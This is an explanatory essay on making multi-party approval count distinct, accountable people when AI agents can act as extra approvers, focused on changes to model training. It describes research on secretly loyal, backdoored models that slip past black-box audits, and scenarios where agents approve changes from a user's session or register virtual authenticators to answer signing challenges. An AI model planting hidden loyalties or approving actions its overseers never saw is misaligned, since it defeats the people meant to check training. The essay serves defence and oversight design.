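# Requiring separate, accountable people for multi-party approval when AI agents do the work

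## Why approval rules ask for two people, and what AI agents change

A two-person rule requires at least two different people to agree to a specified action before it can happen. Armed forces apply such rules to nuclear weapons, banks to payments, and software companies to changes in important code. Multi-party approval is the general form, in which an organisation picks an action, sets the number of people who must approve it, and blocks it until that many have. A related practice, separation of duties, divides a task so that no one person controls all the steps.

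Organisations mostly enforce these rules with software, which cannot observe people directly, so it counts approvals from different accounts. This used to be a fair substitute for counting people, because somebody had to operate each account by hand. AI agents (AI models that carry out multi-step work with software tools on someone's behalf) have made it less reliable, because one person can run a dozen at once and each can appear in the records as a separate actor.

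### Missile keys and bank payments

The US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) required units that handled nuclear weapons to mark out "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people had to be present during any task. Both members of a team had to be trained, certified under a personnel reliability programme, and familiar enough with the task to notice promptly if the other did something wrong. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014), last changed in 2021, likewise requires two authorised people across the services, each able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised procedure.

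Some of the Air Force's smaller provisions show how carefully it defined the two-person requirement. A violation occurred as soon as a lone person in the zone had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if that person touched nothing. The guard who controlled entry to a zone could not team up with someone inside it, and two people who both held only interim certification could not form a team. The provisions also separated duties, so the people who stored the tamper-evident seals could not install them.

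In the control centres for the Minuteman missile, two officers had to turn their keys in unison. The designers put the switches too far apart for one person to reach both, and the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* gives the distance as 12 feet. Even two willing officers could not launch on their own, because the missiles also needed a second "vote" from another control centre or an airborne command post. Air Force Global Strike Command, which operates the missiles, describes requiring votes from separate crews as a guard against one launch centre "going rogue".

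Banks use a simpler arrangement called maker and checker. One employee, the maker, enters a payment. A second, the checker, compares it with the customer's instruction and releases it. The bank's system blocks makers from releasing their own entries. Safe-deposit boxes that need two keys work on a similar idea. In 1975, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder cited both the boxes and the missiles when they set out a design principle called separation of privilege. In a passage that the security specialist Shostack quotes in *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege*, they explained that once a lock needs two keys, different parties can hold them, and then no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it.

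Saltzer and Schroeder allowed the holders of the two keys to be "distinct programs, organizations, or individuals". Two programs are a sensible choice for guarding against software faults, since a bug in one need not be in the other. But if a dishonest employee controls both programs, they amount to a single key.

### Mistakes and dishonesty

The military rules cover two dangers, mistakes and unauthorised actions. The Air Force wrote of an "incorrect act or unauthorized procedure", and the Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept for Nuclear Explosive Operations* similarly refers to accidental and unauthorised actions. A second person helps prevent both, but for different reasons.

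Catching honest mistakes depends on the approvers' competence and attention. Suppose each of two people overlooks a certain kind of fault one time in ten. If their lapses are independent, both will overlook it about one time in a hundred. The gain shrinks if both learned the job from the same faulty checklist, and it vanishes if the checker signs without looking.

That arithmetic is not much use against a dishonest person, because he picks the moment and disguises the act. The checker helps here because she can decide for herself to refuse or report the attempt, and she has a job and a reputation to lose if she goes along with it. Two people can still conspire, but under the rule the dishonest one has to recruit somebody, and every approach to a colleague risks exposure. The second missile crew raises the number of recruits a conspiracy would need.

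A safeguard can therefore serve one purpose and not the other. An automatic test that rejects malformed account numbers will catch many typing errors, but it won't stop a clerk from sending money to his own valid account.

### How software counts to two

A system that enforces a two-person rule has to authenticate users, which means checking who they are, and authorise them, which means determining what they may do. To authenticate, a user presents a credential, which is anything the system accepts as proof of identity, such as a password, a token (a string of characters that a program can present on a user's behalf) or a physical security key. LibreTexts' *Introduction to Secure Systems* illustrates authorisation with electronic banking, where account owners may withdraw money only from their own accounts, while bank staff may, under some conditions, move money between different customers'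 accounts.

A person or an AI agent submits a proposed action. The requester is the person on whose behalf it is submitted. The system holds the action and waits for approvers, the people entitled to give one of the required approvals. As each approval arrives, the system authenticates the account it came from and checks that the account has approval rights and differs from the requester's account and any that has already approved. When the count reaches the required number, the action runs. Commercial products add a good deal to this, but none of these steps examines a human being, so the system treats two credentials as proof that two people agreed.

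AI agents weaken that inference. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, defines an agent as a language model inside a loop. The model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out with whatever tools it has and returns the result to the model, and the loop repeats. One design can run as many instances, each with its own context, and each behaves as a distinct entity. An agent session is one such running instance. Starting several is routine, and Reid and colleagues found that commercial coding agents already launch worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel.

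They also recommend carrying over the rule from human organisations that no single actor should both initiate and approve a consequential action. This is sound advice, but its effect depends heavily on what an organisation counts as an "actor".

### Three actors, one engineer

An engineer at an AI company might want to change the reward settings of a post-training run. Developers use post-training to shape how a model behaves after it has learned from a very large body of text. In one common method, the model produces answers, a procedure scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. The reward settings determine what scores well and by how much. Doubling the weight on one component of the score might take a single line in a configuration file, and that change can alter what the finished model tends to do for everyone who uses it.

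The company requires two approvals for each change, neither from its author. The engineer has three agent sessions open. The first writes the change. The second reviews it and files a favourable report, which the system records as an approval. The third can act through an account with approval rights, and if it approves the change, the count reaches two and the run goes ahead. The log then shows an author and two approvers, although one engineer ran all three sessions.

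The engineer may have set the sessions up to save time, and may sincerely regard the second one as a careful reviewer. Whether a second agent's review has any value is a separate question. She may instead be hiding something, or a thief may have taken over her machine. The log would look the same in all three cases, and also if two colleagues had each spent an hour on the change.

People shared passwords and kept spare accounts long before AI agents existed, but agents make it easier for one person to act as two, and make it look more innocent. Playing two employees by hand takes time, and the person doing it knows that it is a deception, whereas opening another agent session is an ordinary part of the working day. The missile designers put the keys 12 feet apart so that one person could not reach both, but an approval system that counts accounts has no comparable barrier.

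Deterrence also weakens. Reid and colleagues point out that agent identities are transient, so the threat of dismissal or legal liability does not deter agents. A human accomplice might refuse and then tell someone. A model may also refuse, but the engineer can start a new session and reword the request. Reid and colleagues propose that some responsible party must be identifiable and answerable for each agent, but in this example that party is the same engineer for all three agents.

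### Why model training is a hard case

A bad change to a model's training can be harder to notice than a bad bank payment, and the harm can spread much further than the bank's lost money. The worst such change gives the model a secret loyalty, in which it appears to serve its users and developer while covertly advancing someone else's interests.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could make it easier to plant a secret loyalty in a prominent model undetected. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. At the time, planting such a loyalty would have taken a lot of technical work, and colleagues would probably have noticed. As AI systems take over that work, an executive could have them plant the loyalty with few humans involved who might notice. The altered models could then help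 build their successors and pass the loyalty on, until governments and armies were using disloyal systems without knowing it. The argument assumes AI far more capable than the models of early 2025. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept that detection methods will improve too, but they worry that outside auditors may have weaker AI than the company they audit, or too little access to its training data.

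One of their remedies is separation of duties. They want different human teams to control different stages of development, even after AI can do all of the work, and several people to review all the code. They acknowledge that a powerful leader could scrap such rules, but argue that removing easy chances to abuse a position still helps, because many people would do so only if it were easy.

Experiments support one part of this, that a loyalty is hard to find afterwards. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an openly available model, to encourage users towards extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when a user already held extreme views that pointed that way. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of test conversations that met this condition and in at most one in 40 similar conversations that did not.

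Lamerton and Roger then tested the models with five detection techniques that use only a model's inputs and outputs. They detected nothing in any of the models when they didn't know which politician was involved. When they did know, the best result for any technique on the three models was 17%. Reading the training data worked better. Another AI model, asked to rate samples for concern, picked out poisoned examples even when these made up only about 3% of the data, although its precision fell as the share shrank.

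Lamerton and Roger studied models of modest size with one narrow loyalty, which they installed with example conversations, not through reward settings. They did not test methods that look inside a model. Even so, the result favours checking what goes into training, which is where approval rules apply, over relying on questioning the finished model.

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) propose multi-party authorisation at three such points: changes to training datasets, updates to the algorithms that filter the data, and the release of a model into production. The same reasoning applies to reward settings, which also steer what a model learns. Banerjee and Aarne are particularly concerned about insiders in post-training, because attackers usually need inside access to its mostly private data and companies probably vet that data less strictly than public internet text. They also warn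 that strong controls slow work down, which makes companies reluctant to adopt them.

Seniority makes the problem worse because, as Banerjee and Aarne note, executives can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* adds that senior executives and technical leads will be among the last people AI replaces, so they will still have access when most colleagues who might have objected are gone. An approval rule for model training must therefore apply to the people with the most authority to waive it, including those who command the most agents.

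### Five conditions for two real approvals

For two approvals in a log to amount to the agreement of two people, five conditions have to hold.

1. The approvals come from distinct people. Two accounts, or two agent sessions, are not enough if the same person controls both.
2. Each approver performs the act of approval personally. If a colleague's agent can approve the engineer's change while the colleague is at lunch, the colleague has not agreed to anything.
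3. The organisation can trace the request, through however many agents, to the people behind it. Otherwise it cannot tell who the requester is, and cannot stop that person from approving as well.
4. Both approvals refer to one exact action. Someone who agreed to double a reward weight has not agreed to triple it, or to make the same change in another run.
5. The approvers are independent of the requester and answer for their decision. An assistant who dares not refuse the engineer is a second person, but a poor check on her, and so is a colleague who loses nothing by waving the change through.

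## Counting people instead of accounts

Let h(c) be the person who controls credential c, and let r be the requester. Suppose k approvals arrive under credentials c1 to ck. Ordinary approval software checks that these credentials differ. The first condition, distinct people, is stronger and requires h(c1) to h(ck) to differ from each other and from r.

Suppose Ana controls the credentials a1 and a2, Ben controls b1, and a third employee, Carla, requests a change. If the approvals come from a1 and b1, the software counts two credentials, and two people control them. If they come from a1 and a2, the software still counts two credentials, but Ana controls both. If Ana requests the change herself under a1, approvals from a2 and b1 look like agreement from two colleagues, but only Ben has agreed.

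If each credential has only one controller, two people must have used two different credentials. But the use of two credentials proves that two people approved only if nobody controls more than one credential with approval rights. If one person might control up to g of them, k approvals from different credentials guarantee only k/g people, rounded up. With g = 2, two approvals guarantee only one person, and it takes three to guarantee two.

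Control here means actual control, regardless of the name on the account. If a thief takes over Ben's account, h(b1) is the thief, even though every record still shows Ben.

### Two people in all, or two besides the requester

"Two people" can mean a requester plus one approver, or two approvers besides the requester. At its highest level for source code, SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a security framework for software producers, requires two "trusted persons" to agree to each change. SLSA's *Source* specification accepts either the uploader and one reviewer or two reviewers. An older version of the SLSA guidance requires one approval if the proposer is trusted and two otherwise. The AI company in the running example wants two approvals, neither from the author, so it needs three people in all.

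When an agent writes a change, one person may be able to satisfy a rule that requires an author and a reviewer. If an engineer tells an agent to write the change and the system records the agent as the author, the engineer can then approve it as the reviewer. GitHub, the code-hosting service, blocks this for its own Copilot agent. Under the rule in GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, the person who asked for the change may approve it, but that approval does not count towards the required number, so another reviewer has to approve it too. GitHub in effect treats the person behind the agent as the requester, which is the right approach.

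### Hard cases

When a team of administrators shares a login c, h(c) no longer has a single value. Let H(c) be the set of people who can use credential c. Approvals under c1 and c2 guarantee two people only if H(c1) and H(c2) have no member in common, since anyone in both sets could have given both approvals. For example, an administrator who knows the shared password and also has her own account could approve once under each. A shared login can also cause an undercount, because if two administrators each approve under it, the software counts only one approver. The simplest fix is to give shared logins no approval rights.

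Many companies give each administrator two accounts, one for everyday work and one for powerful operations, so that a malicious email opened in the first does not endanger the second. This is good security, but both accounts must count as one person. The older SLSA guidance covers dishonest use of two accounts, where someone proposes a change from one and approves it from the other. Under that guidance, the software producer maps accounts to trusted persons and requires approval from different persons.

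If someone enrolls the same cryptographic key under two names, a check that compares only names won't detect it. Comparing the keys will, but it won't detect one person registering the same physical security key for two accounts, because modern devices create a new cryptographic key for each account, so the two registrations look unrelated.

Giving an agent its own account adds a credential but not another person. The account should be counted as belonging to whoever can direct the agent, and if several people can, it is effectively a shared login. SLSA warns that someone with a personal account and control of a robot account with review rights can defeat two-person review. It therefore requires producers to track everyone who has review permission and can also control a privileged bot. A common remedy is to bar bots from contributing or reviewing, or to ask for more human reviews where they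 do. GitHub now offers a setting, off by default, that counts an approval from its AI reviewer towards the required number (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026).

Split keys look like the most rigorous solution, because the mathematics can require two shares. A dealer divides a key into shares so that, for example, any two recover it but one alone reveals nothing about it. One method uses a straight line and arithmetic with remainders after division by 11. If the secret is 5, the dealer picks a random slope, say 3, and hands out the points (1, 8), (2, 0) and (3, 3) on the line y = 5 + 3x. Any two points determine the line and therefore its value at x = 0, which is the secret. One point alone is compatible with all eleven possible secrets. Real systems use the same method with much larger numbers.

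The arithmetic guarantees that two shares were used, but not that different people held them. Someone with both (1, 8) and (2, 0) can recover the key alone. This can happen innocently, for instance when a colleague leaves and hands over her share for safekeeping. The dealer is another weak point, because whoever split the key knew all of it and may have kept a copy. Some protocols avoid this by having several machines generate the shares jointly, so that nobody ever holds the whole key. Closing an account also doesn't cancel a share. The organisation can issue new shares on a new line, but any two surviving old shares still recover the key, so the safe course after a departure is to replace the key.

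### Why software cannot find the answer by itself

Software cannot, in general, work out h on its own by testing whoever is behind each credential, as Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). He was studying networks in which computers store copies of data on several strangers' machines, so that no one bad machine can destroy it. This protection fails if all the copies go to a single machine using several names. Douceur called the forging of multiple identities a Sybil attack.

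A participant in such a network can learn about the others from a trusted agency, from its own tests, or from what other participants report. Douceur examined the last two sources in the case where there is no trusted agency.

Two parties can prove directly that they are separate only by doing something that one party could not do alone. A tester might send each of them a puzzle that takes a lot of computing to solve within a time limit. But an attacker with ρ times the computing power of the weakest legitimate participant can solve ρ puzzles in that time, and so pass as ρ parties. The tester must also set all the puzzles at once, because otherwise the attacker can solve them one after another and collect an unlimited number of identities.

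Vouching doesn't stop an attacker from gaining extra identities either. If the network admits any newcomer for whom q existing members vouch, an attacker with q identities can use them to vouch for as many more as he likes. Even an attacker with no more power than the weakest member can gain extra identities if the members run their tests at different times, because he can present a different identity to each group.

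Douceur concluded that without a trusted authority, one party can always present several identities, except under conditions he considered unrealistic for large systems. Everyone would need nearly equal resources, all the identity tests would have to run at the same time, and the number of participants required to vouch for each identity would have to exceed the number of bad participants.

The missile switches were the kind of test Douceur had in mind, because one person could not turn both keys. Few such tests remain for approvals made over a network. Asking each approver to write a reasoned comment, or to answer questions at the same moment, would once have strained a person pretending to be two, but someone with a dozen agents can do it easily. In Douceur's terms, agents raise ρ, the ratio of an attacker's resources to those of a minimally capable participant.

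Douceur's proof concerns computers that share no authority, whereas a company has one, because it hired the people. So the proof does not rule out a dependable two-person rule inside a company, but it does mean that the dependability has to come from whoever vouches for each approver. Douceur also warned about systems that implicitly rely on an authority. For example, a company that grants approval rights to anyone with a staff email address makes whoever creates the mailboxes its authority on who exists.

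### Enrolling a workforce

Ensuring that approvers are different people therefore depends on enrolment, when an organisation ties each credential to a particular person. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, trusted certification is the remedy researchers propose most often, but Douceur gave no method for ensuring that each party gets exactly one identity. In practice, somebody has to check this by hand or in person, and the certifying authority must also find and revoke lost or stolen identities.

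The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divide the checking, or identity proofing, into three steps. In resolution, the organisation collects documents and personal details to establish that the applicant is a unique individual among the people it serves. In validation, it confirms that the documents are genuine and the details accurate, partly by comparing them with authoritative records. In verification, it confirms that the documents belong to the applicant, for example by comparing her face with the photograph. It then opens an account for her and binds her credentials to it.

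Resolution matters most for counting people. An employee with a genuine passport can pass validation and verification twice and get two accounts, unless someone checks whether she is already enrolled.

NIST defines three levels of assurance for identity proofing. The first two allow remote proofing, but the second requires more evidence and stricter checks. At the third, a trained staff member sees the applicant on site, either face to face or over video at a kiosk the organisation controls, and collects a biometric such as a facial image. The applicant also receives her first credential at an attended session on site. If that session is separate from the proofing, the organisation must compare her biometric with the one it took earlier, so that nobody else can collect the credential.

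NIST wrote these levels mainly for online services with many users, where travel to an office is a burden. Few people are entitled to approve changes to a frontier model's training, and they probably already come to an office, so the third level would add little burden for a company. It would also remove the easiest way to get a fake applicant through by video, which NIST lists among the threats to enrolment.

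The next step is to link each account to a personnel record. Let p(c) be the person whom the organisation's records show as the holder of credential c. Software cannot observe h(c), but it can look up p(c). It should compare p(c1), p(c2) and the requester's entry instead of account names. Good enrolment makes p agree with h on the first day. The personnel number is a natural value for p if each person has only one. A contractor who later joins the staff may have two, as may someone who leaves and returns under a married name.

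Each person should then have one approver identity, even if they have several accounts. NIST prefers to let people manage several roles within one account, but it requires a provider that allows several accounts per person to keep a map of all those that share a government identifier or the same core details, and to review such cases for possible fraud. Similarly, an approval system would link Ana's everyday and administrator accounts to one record and count that record once.

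The last step is to remove accounts that should no longer be used. NIST requires providers to suspend or close an account promptly in several situations, including compromise, inactivity, a breach of the rules and the holder's death. The guidelines cover identity services, not employment, so leaving a job is not on the list and an employer has to add it. If an account stays open after its owner leaves, anyone who can reset its password can use it as a spare identity. Agents that the departing employee directed also need to be closed or given a new controller on record.

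All of this assumes that the people who run enrolment are honest. Someone who can add approvers without anyone else's agreement can enrol a fictitious colleague and approve changes in that name. If adding an approver takes the agreement of q existing approvers and a change needs k approvals, q conspirators can invent the others they need whenever q is smaller than k. With q = 2 and k = 3, two people can enrol a fictitious third and approve a change on their own. So enrolment should need at least as many people as approval does, or it should belong to people who have no approval rights, such as personnel and security staff acting together.

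*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), a draft specification for signed approval records, requires a second party to sign each new entry in the directory of approvers when the operator of the approval system also runs that directory. Otherwise the operator could enrol its own key under a real approver's name. The draft also requires approvers' identifiers to differ from each other and from the initiator's, but Schrock acknowledges that this does not stop one person who controls several enrolled identities. He leaves that problem to the enrolment process.

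### Communities without personnel records

An open-source project has accounts and a history of contributions, but no payroll. Its maintainers may have worked together for years without meeting or learning each other's legal names. When they promote a contributor based on good work and friendly recommendations, they rely on vouching, which has the weakness that Douceur identified. Attackers have exploited that weakness with invented contributors. The project could ask the few people with approval rights for their passports, but some volunteers would refuse, in some countries with good reason.

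In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to prove that an account belongs to a real person without revealing which one. An issuer, perhaps a government office, checks that an applicant is a person and has not already received a credential from it. The check relies partly on physical-world evidence, such as a visit or a passport. The holder can then register with an online service by sending a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that the holder has a valid credential and has not yet used it with that service, and reveals nothing else. The holder has a different pseudonym at each service, and services and issuers cannot use the credential to link these pseudonyms, even if they pool their records.

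A project could allow one approver account per credential. If it accepted credentials from a single careful issuer, Ana would need somebody else's credential to register a second account, and the project would not need to know her name.

The guarantee is only one credential per person *per issuer*. Adler and colleagues want several issuers, because a single one would hold too much personal information and too much power over who may take part online. Someone could then hold a handful of credentials. This is acceptable for their purpose, since a person with three accounts can do far less damage to a public debate than a person with three thousand. But one extra identity is enough to defeat a two-person rule, and a project that accepts two issuers has set g to 2. The project would have to either accept only one issuer, which would bring back some of the concentration of power that the design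 was meant to avoid, or find another way to link credentials from different issuers to the same person.

To protect privacy, pseudonyms do not carry over between services, so a project cannot tell when the requester on one platform is also the approver on another. The requester and approver therefore both have to register with the same service. The credential also conceals the holder's legal identity, so the project can suspend a dishonest approver but cannot dismiss or sue her without finding out who she is some other way.

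Adler and colleagues themselves discuss several privacy and fairness objections. Some people may fear that others will trace their speech even if the cryptography prevents it, and a dishonest service could trick them into uploading identity documents. A hostile government might deny credentials to dissidents. About 850 million people had no official identity document at the time, so a system that relied on such documents would exclude many of them.

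When the proposal appeared, British Columbia was already issuing a similar credential, and Worldcoin, a related private system, had announced 6 million sign-ups. Adler and colleagues also urged standards bodies to re-examine remote identity checks, because AI could increasingly imitate a live person on video. NIST's older guidance suggested asking applicants to move their heads to show that the video was live, while its final 2025 version requires organisations to protect attended video sessions against injected and altered footage. This requirement does more for conventional enrolment, which a company can use today, than for an anonymous community.

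Lending and sale are harder to prevent because they begin with an honest enrolment. Adler and colleagues foresee "authentication farms", where people pass the personhood check and then hand their accounts to AI systems. Expiry dates and regular re-authentication limit how long a stolen or sold credential stays useful, but a cooperative owner can renew it. Employees can lend their credentials too, though they risk their jobs. If Ben lets Ana's agent use b1, the enrolment was sound and the records show Ben, but h(b1) is Ana.

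## Making sure the person, not their agent, gives the approval

Ben can lose control of his approvals without lending his account to Ana if he leaves his own agent working in a browser where he is logged in. Suppose he tells the agent to clear his routine reviews and goes to lunch. The agent opens Ana's change to the reward settings and presses "approve". Ben directs the agent, so h(b1) is still Ben and the approvals still come from distinct people, even though Ben doesn't know the change exists.

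Ben logged in and his session sent an approval, but he did not make that approval himself. The log does not separate these three facts. A session is the period of access after a login. The server gives Ben's browser a token, and the browser attaches it to every later request so he doesn't have to log in again for each page. Programs that run in a terminal often keep a similar token in a file. An agent that operates the browser or can read the file can send requests in Ben's session, and the server has no way to tell them from his own.

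*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, warns that agents often act indistinguishably from their users. It calls for agents to prove what a user has delegated to them and to be identifiable as separate from that user. An approval system could then reject any approval that arrives under an agent's identity. This works for agents that connect through an official programming interface. But an agent that operates Ben's browser bypasses such interfaces, as the paper acknowledges. It presents only Ben's identity, so the approval system has to ask for something the agent cannot supply from inside the browser.

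### A signature from a separate key

WebAuthn, a standard for logging in with cryptographic keys, offers a way to do this. The current draft is *Web Authentication* (2026), from W3C, the consortium that sets web standards. WebAuthn uses an authenticator, which may be a small USB device, a phone, or a chip or program inside a laptop. At enrolment, Ben's authenticator creates a pair of keys for one website. It keeps the private key, which makes signatures, and the website's server stores the public key, which can check signatures but not make them. A login then goes as follows.

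1. The server generates a random challenge, at least 16 bytes long, and keeps a copy.
2. The browser writes the challenge and the website's address into a short record C. It computes the hash H(C), a fixed-length fingerprint that changes if anything in C changes, and passes it to the authenticator.
3. The authenticator finds the private key for that website and waits for Ben to do something physical, such as touch it.
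4. It signs A ‖ H(C), which means the data A followed by the hash. A contains a hash of the website's identifier, a set of yes-or-no flags and, usually, a counter.
5. The server checks the signature with Ben's public key. It also checks that C contains the challenge it issued and its own address, and that the flags meet its requirements.

The challenge is new each time, so an agent cannot reuse an old signature. C contains the website's address, so a signature that Ben gives to a fake website won't work on the real one. An agent in Ben's browser can start the procedure, but it cannot finish without him if the private key is in a device on his desk.

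This protection depends on the authenticator. W3C permits authenticators made entirely of software, which an agent on the same laptop may be able to access. The standard also defines "virtual authenticators" for testing websites, which can be set to pass every test of consent and identity with nobody present. An agent could not use one to imitate the key Ben has already enrolled. But if registering another key requires only being logged in as Ben, the agent could register a virtual authenticator under his name and answer every later challenge itself.

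A company can close this gap by issuing the keys itself, registering them in person, and accepting no others. Many authenticators can help by providing an attestation, a signed statement of their make and model that the server checks at registration. The company should also refuse keys that can be copied. Some private keys, often called synced passkeys, can move between devices through a cloud account or manual export, and a flag in the authenticator data identifies them. Syncing helps consumers who lose their phones, but an approver's key should exist in only one place.

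### Touching a key and proving who touched it

WebAuthn distinguishes user presence from user verification. A test of user presence shows only that someone interacted with the authenticator, usually by touching it, and anyone can pass it. For user verification, the authenticator itself checks a PIN, a password or a biometric such as a fingerprint before it signs. The signature covers both results because each has its own flag in the authenticator data, which is signed.

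If Ana takes Ben's key from his desk, she can pass the presence test, but she can't pass the verification test unless she knows his PIN. An approval system therefore needs both tests, and its developers must ask for them explicitly. WebAuthn lets a server mark user verification as "required", "preferred" or "discouraged". The default is "preferred", which lets a login succeed even if the authenticator skipped the check.

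If Ben enrols a key with touch alone and user verification starts later, anyone who held the key in the meantime could have set its PIN. W3C therefore tells servers not to rely on a key's first verified response until the user has proved his identity by some other means of similar strength.

Even user verification does not identify Ben. It indicates that the same "user" performed each verified signing, and W3C counts everyone who shares an authenticator as one user. The server cannot distinguish between two colleagues who know the same PIN or have both stored a fingerprint on the device. The signature can be traced to a key, but only the company's enrolment records connect that key to Ben.

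### Approving an action instead of logging in

Most systems use WebAuthn at login and then rely on the session. Ben's agent exploited this arrangement at lunchtime. Requiring a fresh signature for each approval would have stopped the agent, because Ben was not there to touch the key.

If the challenge is merely random, though, the signature proves only that somebody used Ben's key at that moment. The link to Ana's change exists in the approval system's own database, where a fault or a dishonest administrator could attach the signature to something else. The remedy is to compute the challenge from the action:

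challenge = H(action, approver, expiry time, n)

Here n is a nonce, a random number used once. Schrock's draft on approval records specifies a version of this with a few more fields, and requires user verification for keys held in approvers' devices. The nonce must have at least 128 bits, the 16 bytes that WebAuthn recommends for a challenge. This makes the result as hard to predict as an ordinary random challenge. In Schrock's example, the approver has 15 minutes to sign.

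Suppose Ben signs a challenge computed from "double the reward weight in run 17". If someone later presents his signature with "triple the reward weight in run 17", the server computes a different hash and the check fails. Schrock also has approvers sign their refusals, so nobody can quietly remove a "no" from the record and ask again under the same authorisation.

This still leaves Ben dependent on his screen. An ordinary security key has no display, so he reads the change in the browser and then touches a device that shows him nothing. If an intruder or a misdirected agent controls the browser, it can display the doubling while sending the key a challenge for the tripling. It can also wait until Ben expects to touch his key for an unrelated login and put the approval in its place. In either case Ben touched his own key, and the signature is valid for a change he never saw. (Whether he would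 have understood the change is a further question.)

### Confirming on a second device

Google has described how it handles a related problem in its own systems. Its engineers start sensitive requests from centrally managed workstations. A second person's approval protects against a rogue employee and the compromise of one workstation. But the workstations are similar, so an attacker who can take over one may be able to take over several, including the approver's.

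The classic answer is to give each engineer a second, more secure workstation. Google found this expensive and hard to sustain because people ended up wanting the same features on both machines. For certain very risky operations, it instead uses a hardened phone, in a scheme it calls three-factor authorization. The engineer sends a request from the workstation, and a separate confirmation service shows it to the same engineer on the phone. Once the engineer acknowledges it, the confirmation service sends a cryptographically signed approval to the production service, which will not act without one. Google says phones are easier to lock down because people tolerate restrictions on them, such as a short list of permitted apps and connections.

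Confirmation by phone guards against a broad compromise of workstations. Google acknowledges that it does not by itself stop a dishonest insider, who will confirm his own request. Google suggests combining phone confirmation from the requester with a simple web-based approval from another person.

An agent that controls Ben's browser can press the button on a simple approval page, even if Ana confirmed her request on her phone. Approvers therefore need a second device at least as much as requesters do. Ben's phone should show the exact action, in text that the approval server generates from the stored change, and hold the key that signs the approval. The agent must have no access to the phone, so the laptop must not be able to operate its screen remotely.

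Anyone who can start a request can make a prompt appear on a phone from anywhere, whereas an attacker has to be physically near a USB or Bluetooth key to use it. W3C warns that users can be tricked into authorising malicious requests that start remotely, even if the authenticator checks for a touch. Requiring the approver to find the request partly addresses this. Google describes a basic form of its scheme in which users open the confirmation page on their phones themselves, which is harder to do absent-mindedly than tapping a notification.

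### A regulation that counts the people needed for misuse

Drug regulators faced the problem of personal signatures long before AI agents. *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (eCFR, 1997), which is Part 11 of Title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, sets out when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts electronic signatures as equivalent to handwritten ones. It covers records that FDA rules require, so it does not govern the training of AI models, but its wording closely fits the needs of a two-person rule.

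Each signature must be unique to one person and never reused by or reassigned to anyone else. The organisation must verify that person's identity before issuing it. A signature that does not rely on biometrics must have at least two components, such as an identification code and a password, and only its genuine owner may use it. The organisation must also run the system so that attempted use by anyone else "requires collaboration of two or more individuals". The requirement is stricter for biometric signatures, which must be designed so that only the owner can use them.

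Most security rules require strong passwords or several authentication factors but don't specify how many people it must take to impersonate someone. The collaboration requirement sets that number at two or more. So if a record in a compliant system bears the signatures of Ana and Ben, no one person could have produced it alone. If both signatures are genuine, Ana and Ben both took part, and if either was misused, at least two people collaborated in the misuse.

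Adding agents does not change the number of individuals collaborating. Part 11 does not define "individual", but it refers to an individual's physical features and handwriting, so the natural reading is a human being. If Ana and three agents can sign as Ben, only one individual has collaborated and the system fails the requirement. If Ben's own agent signs with his password at his request, it plausibly breaks the rule that only the owner may use a signature, although the drafters were unlikely to have had such a case in mind in 1997.

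The collaboration requirement guarantees only that at least two people are involved, but the AI company in the running example needs three. If Ana and a corrupt administrator can together sign as both Ben and Carla, two people can give all three approvals while the system still meets the requirement. To guarantee three people, the company would have to ensure that misusing any signature took at least three.

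A security key with a PIN has two components, but that alone does not satisfy the collaboration requirement, because one person could still get both. A thief could watch Ben type his PIN and then take the key. An administrator who can issue a replacement key in Ben's name and choose its PIN would also have both. The words "administered and executed" in the regulation extend the requirement to that administrator's work, so replacing a key should take two people, as enrolment should.

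One provision of Part 11 is too weak for a workplace with many agents. When someone signs several records in a single continuous period of access, only the first signing requires every signature component. Each later signing requires just one component, provided that only its owner can use it. In 1997, this saved technicians from retyping their identification codes for every record. Today, if the remaining component is a password stored in the browser, an agent can supply it for every record after the first. A company that borrows the wording of Part 11 for changes to model training should omit this exception and require every component for each signing.

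These provisions were all in force in the eCFR text of 6 August 2026. In 2023, FDA amended the section containing the uniqueness requirement but kept the requirement, and the edition lists no amendment to the section on collaboration since 1997. According to a summary by DiMe, a digital medicine society, FDA's guidance for clinical investigations still treats electronic signatures that meet Part 11 as equivalent to those on paper. FDA does not intend to assess whether outside data sources, such as hospitals' health-record systems, comply with Part 11, but a study's sponsor remains responsible for the quality of the data it submits.

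### Lent keys and automatic touches

Ben can still defeat all of this, deliberately or carelessly, by giving Ana his key and PIN before he goes on holiday. WebAuthn will then treat the two of them as one user. Under Part 11, the loan breaks the rule that only the owner may sign. But it doesn't breach the collaboration requirement, because Ben and Ana are two individuals who collaborated, even though only Ana looked at the change.

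He can also keep the key to himself and touch it whenever an agent asks. W3C's definition of consent includes reading and understanding the prompt, but the authenticator can detect only the touch. South expects people to face thousands of authorisation requests as agents multiply, and to start approving them by reflex. Entering a PIN slows Ben down a little, though people type PINs by reflex too. It probably helps more to keep requests rare by letting agents do routine work without a signature and requiring one only for changes to things like reward settings. However, South points out that broad advance permission gives agents more power than any one task needs.

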